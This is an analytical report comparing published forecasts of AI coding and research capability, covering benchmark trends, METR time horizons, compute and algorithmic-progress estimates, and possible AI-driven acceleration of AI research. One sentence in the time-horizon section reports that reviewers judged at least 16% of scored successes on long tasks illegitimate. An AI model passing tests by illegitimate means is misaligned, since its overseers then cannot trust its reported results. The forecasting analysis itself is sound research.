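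Researchers have begun to build larger tasks. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) presents RepoFactory, in which an agent must rebuild an entire Python project from a specification. It includes only projects under 40,000 lines and excludes those that depend on outside services or special hardware. SWE-rebench V2 also excludes systems that need several services or an external database, which are common in business software. Passing tests is also weak evidence that code is easy to maintain, and maintainability matters more as projects get larger.

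Long tasks also need far more computing. If one attempt uses 10 million tokens, 32 attempts at a task use 320 million, about 170 times as many as 32 of the 60,000-token attempts in SWE-Universe. Cheaper chips therefore matter more for training on long tasks than for another pass over old code.

The second case is stronger for the leading models, because results improved more reliably with checking than with added tasks, and hard tasks need the best tests. Computing can probably replace much of the missing text by 2031, but it will be slower to supply difficult problems that come with trustworthy checks. Token count therefore greatly understates the value of a well-kept public project with a clear history and thorough tests, and a million small repositories without tests may add very little.

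## Testing published forecasts against results

Scaling laws predict error and training experiments measure gains in small models, but neither predicts when the best models will be able to do a particular kind of work. Forecasters estimate these dates in four ways: extending the trend in a benchmark's scores, predicting ability from training compute, extending the trend in time horizons, or modeling AI research itself. Several groups published forecasts of each kind in 2025, early enough to compare with results.

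### Extending the trend in test scores

In February 2025 Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six versions of this method. The simplest fits an S-shaped curve to the record scores on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

where x is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute. The other versions first fit a straight line from x to a general measure of ability, and then a curve from that measure to the score. One measure was Elo, a rating from a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The other, PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's scores on many benchmarks.

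The researchers fitted each version to older models, then used it to predict the scores of newer models that set records. The table shows the typical error, where 0.1 means ten percentage points.

| Route to the score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date predicted better than compute on both indirect routes. But across all 38 models, including those that set no records, compute was the better predictor (0.102 against 0.146). A release date doesn't indicate a model's size, but record-setting models released at about the same time tend to share similar methods and large budgets. The date therefore works well for the leading models, as a proxy for all their inputs combined.

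Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on the date and Elo because developers had mostly stopped publishing training compute. They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which is the work put into getting the best out of a given model with prompts, tools and agent software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple agent and 62.2% in the best public one. For January 2026 they forecast 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high, and they expected the high-elicitation score to reach 90% around March.

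The best score was about 70% in September 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% by June 2026. Extending the high-elicitation curve through its two points gives roughly 93% for June, so the forecast was slightly too low. Developers' published scores can't be used to test the low-elicitation forecast, because that would require running newer models in the same simple agent with its 50-message limit.

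Forecasts for RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks from METR, are harder to judge because METR now includes the tasks in its time horizon measurements, which don't show the score on any one group of tasks. A score of 1 matches an expert baseline. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 0.73 for January 2026 and a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) reported that by April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached about 0.6 on five of the tasks when it could make several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the earlier forecast was too conservative, and their own curve reached 1.5 during 2026.

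### Saturation and leaked answers

Very different forecasts can look equally good when benchmark scores are near the maximum. On the high-elicitation curve, a month of progress adds nearly four percentage points when the score is 50%, but less than one when it is 95%. If ability had improved twice as fast after January 2026, the curve would have reached about 97% in June instead of 93%, a difference that a few faulty tasks could hide.

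New public code can raise a model's score on SWE-bench Verified without making it better at programming, because a model trained on later copies of the benchmark's source projects may have seen the fixes in its training data. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the tasks and solves 60% of the rest, it scores 68% rather than 60%, which puts it two to three months ahead on the forecast curve.

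### Predicting ability from compute

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, first projects how much compute developers will use. It then identifies benchmarks on which scores have begun to rise with compute, and extends the trends in those scores.

The forecasters give two reasons for treating compute as the limiting input. First, most important new methods have worked by letting developers use more compute, and researchers need compute to discover them. Second, developers can use compute to generate data when human text runs short. These are reasons to expect the trends to continue, but the forecast dates come from trends in scores. The direct link between compute and scores is loose, with training compute accounting for a little under half of the variation across models on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

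For software, Epoch AI expected models to solve SWE-bench in 2026 and RE-Bench in 2027. It expected that by 2030 models would fix problems, add features and write difficult but well-defined scientific software on their own. The SWE-bench forecast was right. The 2030 forecast already looks cautious compared with what Fable 5.2 can do, but Epoch AI presented it as a minimum. It said the main uncertainty was whether open-ended work would still need close human supervision.

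### Extending the time horizon trend

To calculate a time horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. In terms of task length, it has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which corresponds to a k of about 1.05. With that k, it would succeed on about 18% of four-hour tasks.

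The table's values up to November 2025 come from data published by Epoch AI. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's November update.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
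| GPT-2 | November 2019 | 2 seconds | 0 to 8 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 29 to 93 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week | Not given |

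METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's later fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months in the November update, which means tenfold growth a year.

Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes would have given about 7 hours by November 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate in April 2025 was a doubling every 4.5 months, which would have given about 23 hours. The actual doubling time was just under four months, if a work week is 40 hours. Cotra's forecast was also too low. In January 2026 she expected 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about half her central estimate within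 weeks, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached roughly her 80th percentile.

### How far to trust the horizons

When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well as the horizons.

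A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI systems, difficulty barely rose as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes, then rose almost steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models had horizons between 5 and 30 minutes for most of 2023 and 2024, so the growth in their horizons probably exaggerated progress in those years.

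On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, according to Metavert. Calculation errors can also inflate results. METR first reported a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered it to 12 after correcting a mistake.

The most important limitation is the kind of work measured. For the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon on checkable tasks therefore doesn't mean a model can replace an engineer for a week.

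### What happens if compute growth slows

A straight extrapolation of time horizons assumes that whatever drives them will keep growing at the same rate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker worked out what should happen to horizons if compute growth slows. They started from the observation that time horizons and the total compute developers used for research and training had each grown at a constant rate since 2019.

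They then assumed two equations. With Y as the time horizon, C as training compute, E as the compute used for experiments and A as the gain from algorithmic progress, these are

Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = m × E^λ / A^β

where m, λ and β are constants. The first equation makes the horizon depend on effective compute alone. In the second, more experiments speed up algorithmic progress, while past progress makes further gains harder to find.

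If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. At that point A grows λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute, the result is

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Since both growth rates had been constant, ε must have been constant too. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of the horizon. At OpenAI, the two had grown at nearly the same rate, so each doubling of compute came with about one doubling of the horizon.

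The researchers checked whether ε is constant by comparing smaller and larger models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same methods, so most of the difference between them comes from compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model's compute was divided between model size and training data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. The gains seemed to shrink slightly for the largest models, and two families provide only limited evidence that ε is constant.

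Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projection, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. They projected that a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the projected delay was seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks because more of the compute growth they need comes after the slowdown. If the gains from compute shrink at larger scales, the delay for a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

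One objection is that the formula leaves out researchers, both human and AI. Including human researchers changes the result little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. Including AI researchers could change it much more, because the second equation rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own methods without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a loop begins.

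Progress so far has been faster than their baseline. Starting from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time would reach 40 hours around the start of 2028, but METR found roughly that horizon in 2026. Anthropic's recent acceleration, which METR did not attribute to training compute, also raises doubts about strict proportionality. The company's score on a combined index of tests rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. However, the formula uses total compute, including experiments, so increased compute for experiments could still explain part of the acceleration.

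### Modelling AI research itself

The most ambitious forecasts estimate how much AI systems speed up the research that produces better systems, and include that feedback loop in a month-by-month simulation of progress.

The best-known example is Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast of when an AI company would have a superhuman coder. It supported *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic defined a superhuman coder as an AI agent that the company could run, with 5% of its computing power, in 30 times the number of its research engineers. Each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

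Their simpler method extended the 80% time horizon from 15 minutes. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks. Counting 2,000 working hours a year, that takes about 16 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they would last until spring 2031. Lifland gave equal weight, 45%, to a case in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The same 16 doublings then end in spring 2028, and any number of doublings takes at most

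4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028. The final forecasts also included faster research thanks to AI and a few months to make the agents fast and cheap enough.

This method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. Allowing for other factors moved Lifland's median to 2030 and Jurkovic's to 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 had been their most likely single year, not their median.

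In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, replaced the method with a more detailed one, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It uses the horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute full automation of coding requires, and then projects training compute, computing for experiments, staff and AI assistance. With central settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved back by five years, from January 2027 to December 2031:

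- about two years because AI systems would speed up research less before they could automate coding;
- about one year because the growth of computing and staff would slow;
- about one year because the old method had left out the computing needed for experiments;
- about one year from other revised estimates, mostly of the horizon trend.

Assumptions about computing therefore explain up to two of the five years. The group said improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. It did not model data separately, but assumed that data improves in proportion to algorithmic progress. Lifland moved his personal forecast later partly because a shortage of data might slow progress. Public code affects the forecasts only through judgements of that kind.

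*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a slightly different milestone, the automated coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because the time horizons measured by METR were growing faster. He also cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do.

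*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and the level needed for an automated coder at 20, with a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The starting point is very uncertain, since a METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's employees estimated about 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by about a year.

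The horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, but the same people chose the settings for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence for those dates than it appears.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecast for a harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, into 2027. Such a system would let a company replace all its human researchers with AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had previously put the odds of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The forecast changed mainly because of METR's estimate for Anthropic, which the group took to mean that AI was already making progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

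| Update | Milestone | Old date | New date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder, central settings | January 2027 | December 2031 | Changes to the model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | Around the end of 2028 | 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

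The intermediate predictions in *AI 2027* can already be checked, though its later dates are still in the future. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. *AI 2027* therefore predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred on most of its own measures, while the trend of time horizons doubling every seven months predicted much slower progress than occurred.

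None of the 2026 changes came from new data on chip prices or public code. In August, Halstead noted that the group had not updated its computing projections since December and that he now expected higher investment.

### The acceleration in 2024

All these forecasts depend on whether the fast growth of recent years will last. Epoch AI analyzed the scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 on its combined index of AI capabilities. Two straight lines joined at April 2024 fitted the record scores better than one line. The yearly gain rose from 8.3 points before the break to 15.5 after it. The 90% interval for the increase is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the break could lie anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

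The evidence for a faster trend is fairly good, since the two-line version did better in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. The evidence for a sudden break is weaker, because there were only 17 record-setting models and Epoch AI did not test a curve that speeds up smoothly.

Reinforcement learning is the most popular explanation for the faster growth. Developers began to expand it quickly in 2024 from a small base, and they can't keep up that pace forever. In December 2025 Kokotajlo argued that growth should return towards its older rate once reinforcement learning made up most of training compute. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. No slowdown had appeared in METR's time horizons by November 2026, but the two years don't end until December 2027.

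A second explanation is that horizons naturally grow faster as they lengthen, because the skills needed for a one-month task are nearly enough for a two-month one. Kokotajlo doubted this, since other benchmarks had sped up at the same time and he saw no reason to expect the same pattern in them. Fithian's results also make it harder to attribute the acceleration to the scale. If horizons overstated progress between 2 and 30 minutes, growth before the acceleration was slower than it looked.

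AI assistance with research is a third possible explanation, but it fits the later acceleration at Anthropic better than the one in 2024, when the tools were much weaker.

Cheaper chips and public code may both have supported progress, but neither sped up early enough to explain why progress accelerated. The jump in computing per dollar that came with Blackwell chips followed the break in Epoch AI's index, and the stock of public code seems to have grown at a fairly steady rate throughout.

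### Whether any forecast isolates a cause

When all the inputs grow exponentially, it is impossible to tell from a trend over time which of them produced it. Suppose that each year training compute grows fivefold, public code grows by 25% and the time horizon grows 3.3-fold. The horizon is then proportional to compute raised to the power 0.74, and also to the stock of public code raised to the power 5.3. Both formulas fit the past perfectly. The second implies that doubling public code would multiply the horizon by about 40, which nobody believes, but we can't rule it out from the trend alone.

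Forecasts based on release dates don't separate the inputs at all. Research models have separate terms for them, but the modellers set many of the effects by judgement. Forecasts based on compute do somewhat better, though they need an added assumption about prices to separate cheaper chips from larger budgets. Under Whitfill and colleagues' formula, if a developer's budget stayed constant and computing per dollar rose 49% a year, its models' time horizon would double about every 1.7 years, compared with every seven months on the original trend.

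The comparison within the Llama and Qwen families comes closest to isolating the effect of compute, because methods and data change little between models of different sizes. It gives a smaller effect than the full formula because it leaves out the better methods that extra experiments produce. With its slope of 0.45, the same gain in computing per dollar would double the horizon only every 3.8 years.

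No published forecast offers a similar comparison for public code. A direct test would be to train several models with the same compute and methods on snapshots of public code from different years, and measure their time horizons. The snapshots would have to leave out the projects used in the measurement, because newer snapshots would otherwise contain more of the answers.

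## Building a forecast to the end of 2031

Without that experiment, a forecaster has to combine separate estimates of each input. Most of the work is one multiplication:

growth in effective compute = gain in computing per dollar × growth in spending × gain from better methods

Public code needs separate treatment because it adds training material, not FLOP. All the multiples below cover the five years from December 2026.

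### Three spending cases

If price-performance rises 49% a year, a dollar buys 7.3 times as much computing after five years. The table combines that gain with three paths for spending on the largest training runs.

| Spending on a run | Growth in spending | Growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | 7.3× |
| 3.5× a year for two years, then 1.5× | 41× | about 300× |
| 3.5× a year throughout | 525× | about 3,900× |

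Constant spending looks unlikely, but it isolates the effect of cheaper chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending was growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. The middle case follows the common expectation that growth in compute will slow. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), for example, projected a slowdown by about 2029 because of limits on investment or chip factories.

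Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the middle case ends near 1.5 × 10²⁹, slightly above what *AI in 2030* projected for the largest runs. The third case ends near 1.9 × 10³⁰. Even with 8-bit numbers throughout, a two-month run of that size would need about 170 sites as powerful as Meta's Hyperion. If chips start at New Carlisle's 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and their efficiency improves by a third a year, the run would draw about 240 gigawatts, more than the 200 gigawatts that JLL expects for all the world's data centres in 2030. Stretching the run to six months would cut the power demand to 80 gigawatts, still two-fifths of that total. The third case is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

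### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is usually expressed as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) describes two ways to estimate it. The simpler way is to pick a score and plot the least training compute that any model had used to reach it by each date. If that amount falls from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, progress was fivefold. Few models have known training compute, so one pair of models can distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, which implies progress of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year.

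The other way is to fit a formula to many models at once:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6. The result is very sensitive to k, which the paper estimates by comparing models of different sizes within a family. Across three families, the yearly factor ranged from 1 to 50.

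| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Published methods and datasets, small models | 1.6× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Individual improvements from 2012 to 2023, extrapolated to large models | 2.1× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open-weight models | about 3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined test scores | 6× |
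| Epoch AI | Best guess, including later training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Models catching up with earlier ones | about 60× |

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The figure describes how much less compute later models need to reach a level that others have already reached. Developers can achieve this partly by distilling a stronger model, which the leading developer can't do.

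At the low end, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of each year's published model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs 3.7 times. Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may therefore be better selection of data. The experiment used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested general knowledge, not coding. Patel and Han also think careful selection may matter less for large models.

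The calculations below use 3.5× as the central rate, because Whitfill and colleagues derived it together with the relation between compute and time horizons. The low and high rates are 2× and 10×.

### The argument that progress depends on scale

Using these rates means assuming that methods improve at the same pace however much developers spend. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dispute that in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed individual improvements from a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient as for an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times.

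The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with model size. These results, extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data produced 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both save more compute in larger runs. Much of the measured algorithmic progress may therefore have come from using a few old ideas at increasing scale. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

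Epoch AI points out that the study's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so its conclusions require extrapolation across about five powers of ten. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI adds that models had improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

### Effective compute and public code

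Multiplying each spending case by five years of algorithmic progress gives the growth in effective compute.

| Spending | Algorithms 2× a year | 3.5× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 240× | 3,900× | 730,000× |
| 3.5×, then 1.5× | 9,700× | 160,000× | 30 million× |
| 3.5× throughout | 120,000× | 2 million× | 390 million× |

The choice of algorithmic rate changes the result more than the choice of spending path. The last figure in each row is about 3,100 times the first, while figures within a column differ by up to a factor of 525.

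Public code growing at 20% to 30% a year would reach 2.5 to 3.7 times its present stock, before accounting for any loss of quality. The scaling law from Luo and colleagues can express that growth as compute. The starting point is their formula's 9.6-billion-parameter model, trained on one pass over 4.9 trillion tokens. With the middle case's 300-fold increase in training compute, the model's error above the floor falls to 0.01294 if there is no new code and to 0.00976 if the stock of code grows 25% a year.

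If code were unlimited, the error above the floor would fall in proportion to compute^−0.185. The extra reduction is then worth

(0.01294 / 0.00976)^(1/0.185) ≈ 4.6 times as much compute

The range is 3.6 to 5.9 for growth of 20% to 30%, and the figure is about 3.2 if only useful code counts. If spending stays constant, new code helps only as much as multiplying compute by 1.7, because the model is then too small to make full use of it.

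### Freezing one input at a time

As the table shows, effective compute grows less if one input stays at its December 2026 level while everything else follows the middle case with the central algorithmic rate.

| Frozen input | Growth in effective compute | Doublings lost, out of 17.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160,000× | 0 |
| Public code | 35,000× | 2.2 |
| Chip prices | 22,000× | 2.9 |
| Spending | 3,900× | 5.4 |
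| Algorithms | 300× | 9.0 |

Cheaper chips provide about 17% of the doublings. That share rises to 22% if algorithms improve only twofold a year, and falls to 12% if they improve tenfold. Higher spending provides nearly twice as many doublings as cheaper chips in the middle case, even though spending growth slows sharply after 2028.

The figure for public code is high because it counts every new token as useful and assumes that the developer trains on each token once and has no private code or generated tasks to use instead. Freezing the amount of public code causes almost no loss if computing can fully replace new code, but otherwise the loss is close to that from freezing chip prices.

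The popular forecast relies on only two of these inputs, cheaper chips and new code. If spending and algorithms stayed constant, these two together would have the same effect as increasing compute about 12.5 times, or 3.6 doublings.

### Where the inputs depend on each other

In practice, freezing one input would change the others. Constant chip prices would probably discourage some spending, so the true loss would be larger than 2.9 doublings. Constant spending would slow improvements in algorithms, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments and less chance to benefit from methods that work best at large scale.

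The contributions of public code and algorithms also overlap. Better filters for code and software that turns repositories into tasks with tests both count as algorithmic progress, but they need a large stock of code to draw on. Some of the nine doublings listed under algorithms in the table would disappear if developers had no suitable code to work with.

The most important of these links is between compute and algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues found that the time horizon doubles about once for each doubling of OpenAI's compute. This rule already includes the better methods that extra compute brings, so it is a useful opposite extreme to a fixed 3.5× a year.

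### Converting the cases to coding ability

One conversion uses Epoch AI's combined index of test scores. The AI Futures Project assumes that the index rises by a constant number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Five years of growth can then be expressed in years of progress at the present pace:

years of progress = log(five-year growth in effective compute) / log(present yearly growth)

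At the central rate, effective compute now grows by a factor of 3.5 × 1.49 × 3.5 = 18.3 a year. If spending stays constant, it will grow by a factor of about 3,900 by the end of 2031, which equals log 3,900 / log 18.3, or about 2.8 years of progress at the present rate. This result is fairly stable under different assumptions about algorithmic progress, because a higher algorithmic rate raises both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Epoch AI puts the present pace at 14 points a year.

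| Spending | Years of progress, algorithms at 2× to 10× a year | Index points | Years of progress if algorithms depend entirely on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.3 to 3.4 | 33 to 48 | 1.2 |
| 3.5×, then 1.5× | 3.9 to 4.4 | 55 to 61 | 3.5 |
| 3.5× throughout | 5 | 70 | 5 |

Time horizons are easier to picture but less reliable. The next table shows the horizons we get by applying Whitfill and colleagues' slope of 0.454 to effective compute, starting from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about one 40-hour work week. A working year is taken as 2,000 hours.

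| Spending | 50% horizon, algorithms at 3.5× a year | 50% horizon if algorithms depend entirely on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 months | 7 weeks |
| 3.5×, then 1.5× | 4.6 years | 6 years |
| 3.5× throughout | 15 years | 77 years |

In the middle case, the horizon is 1.3 years with the low algorithmic rate and 50 years with the high one. If spending stayed constant and methods did not improve, cheaper chips and new public code would lengthen the horizon from one week to about three weeks.

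The relation may underestimate growth in the horizon. When effective compute grows 18.3-fold a year, it predicts the horizon grows 3.7-fold, but METR recently measured about tenfold growth. Algorithms would have to improve about 32-fold a year to match that, a rate still within Epoch AI's interval. *METR Time Horizons*, an independent analysis of METR's January data, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

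If tenfold growth lasted until the end of 2031, the horizon would be 2,000 working years. Converting the horizon into working time stops being informative long before that. Even the one-week starting point is partly an extrapolation, because it is well above the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably.

Longer tests are hard to make. In *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a METR researcher explains that MirrorCode, a new set of long tasks, was already partly saturated while its makers were still building it. In practice, a model with a ten-month horizon could still finish larger projects alone than one with a three-week horizon. For horizons of several years, we can say only that a model would probably pass any test of this kind that people could afford to build.

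### How much AI speeds up its own development

So far the calculation assumes that algorithms improve at a fixed rate or at one tied to computing. AI systems that do research could raise that rate. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

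A rise in the work that AI does is not an equal rise in progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, started from Anthropic's report that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and other work has not sped up, output per researcher rises by

8^0.5 = 2.83

Research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, that the pace of progress varies with labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, progress is 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, Kwa's estimate for researchers drops from 2.83 to between 1.84 and 2.08, and progress is only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

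Other evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't establish the size of the effect. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long contributions to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI. The share of days with more than 24 hours' worth of work rose from 2% to 8% in a year. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less.

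Researchers disagree about how much labour must speed up to double overall progress. Kwa's rule gives 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 and says the AI Futures Project's model implies around 8. Anthropic has suggested a far higher figure.

Even a moderate effect matters over five years. If algorithmic progress ran 1.77 times as fast throughout, yearly gains would rise from 3.5-fold to 9.2-fold. With constant spending, the horizon would then reach 7.6 years instead of 10 months, which is longer than in the middle case without the speed-up. Recent trends may already include part of this effect, so adding the full effect to them would count that part twice.

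### Whether experiments remain limited by computing

A stronger claim is that the feedback could keep accelerating. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the total research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. If r is above 1, each improvement provides enough extra AI labour to make the next one come sooner, whereas progress slows if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, at which the pace would increase tenfold within about 18 months of full automation if nothing else limited it.

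Some of the gains attributed to researchers in those estimates may have come from larger training runs. Epoch AI raises this objection in its review of algorithmic progress, but also argues that using a faster rate of past progress would increase the estimates.

The computing needed for experiments is the other obstacle. If AI gave a laboratory 100 times as much research labour but no more chips, progress would be 12.6 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule. But if each idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, extra labour soon achieves nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested which description is closer using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two versions of their analysis gave conflicting answers. Chan and colleagues interpret the result to mean that a self-sustaining acceleration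 is impossible without more chips if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

AI researchers could partly get around this by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) measures that skill by comparing the computing needed for a model's proposed experiments with that needed for an expert's. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from another group in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research problems with checkable answers. Better choices make each chip more productive, but some methods that look good in small models fail in large ones, and only a large experiment can show that.

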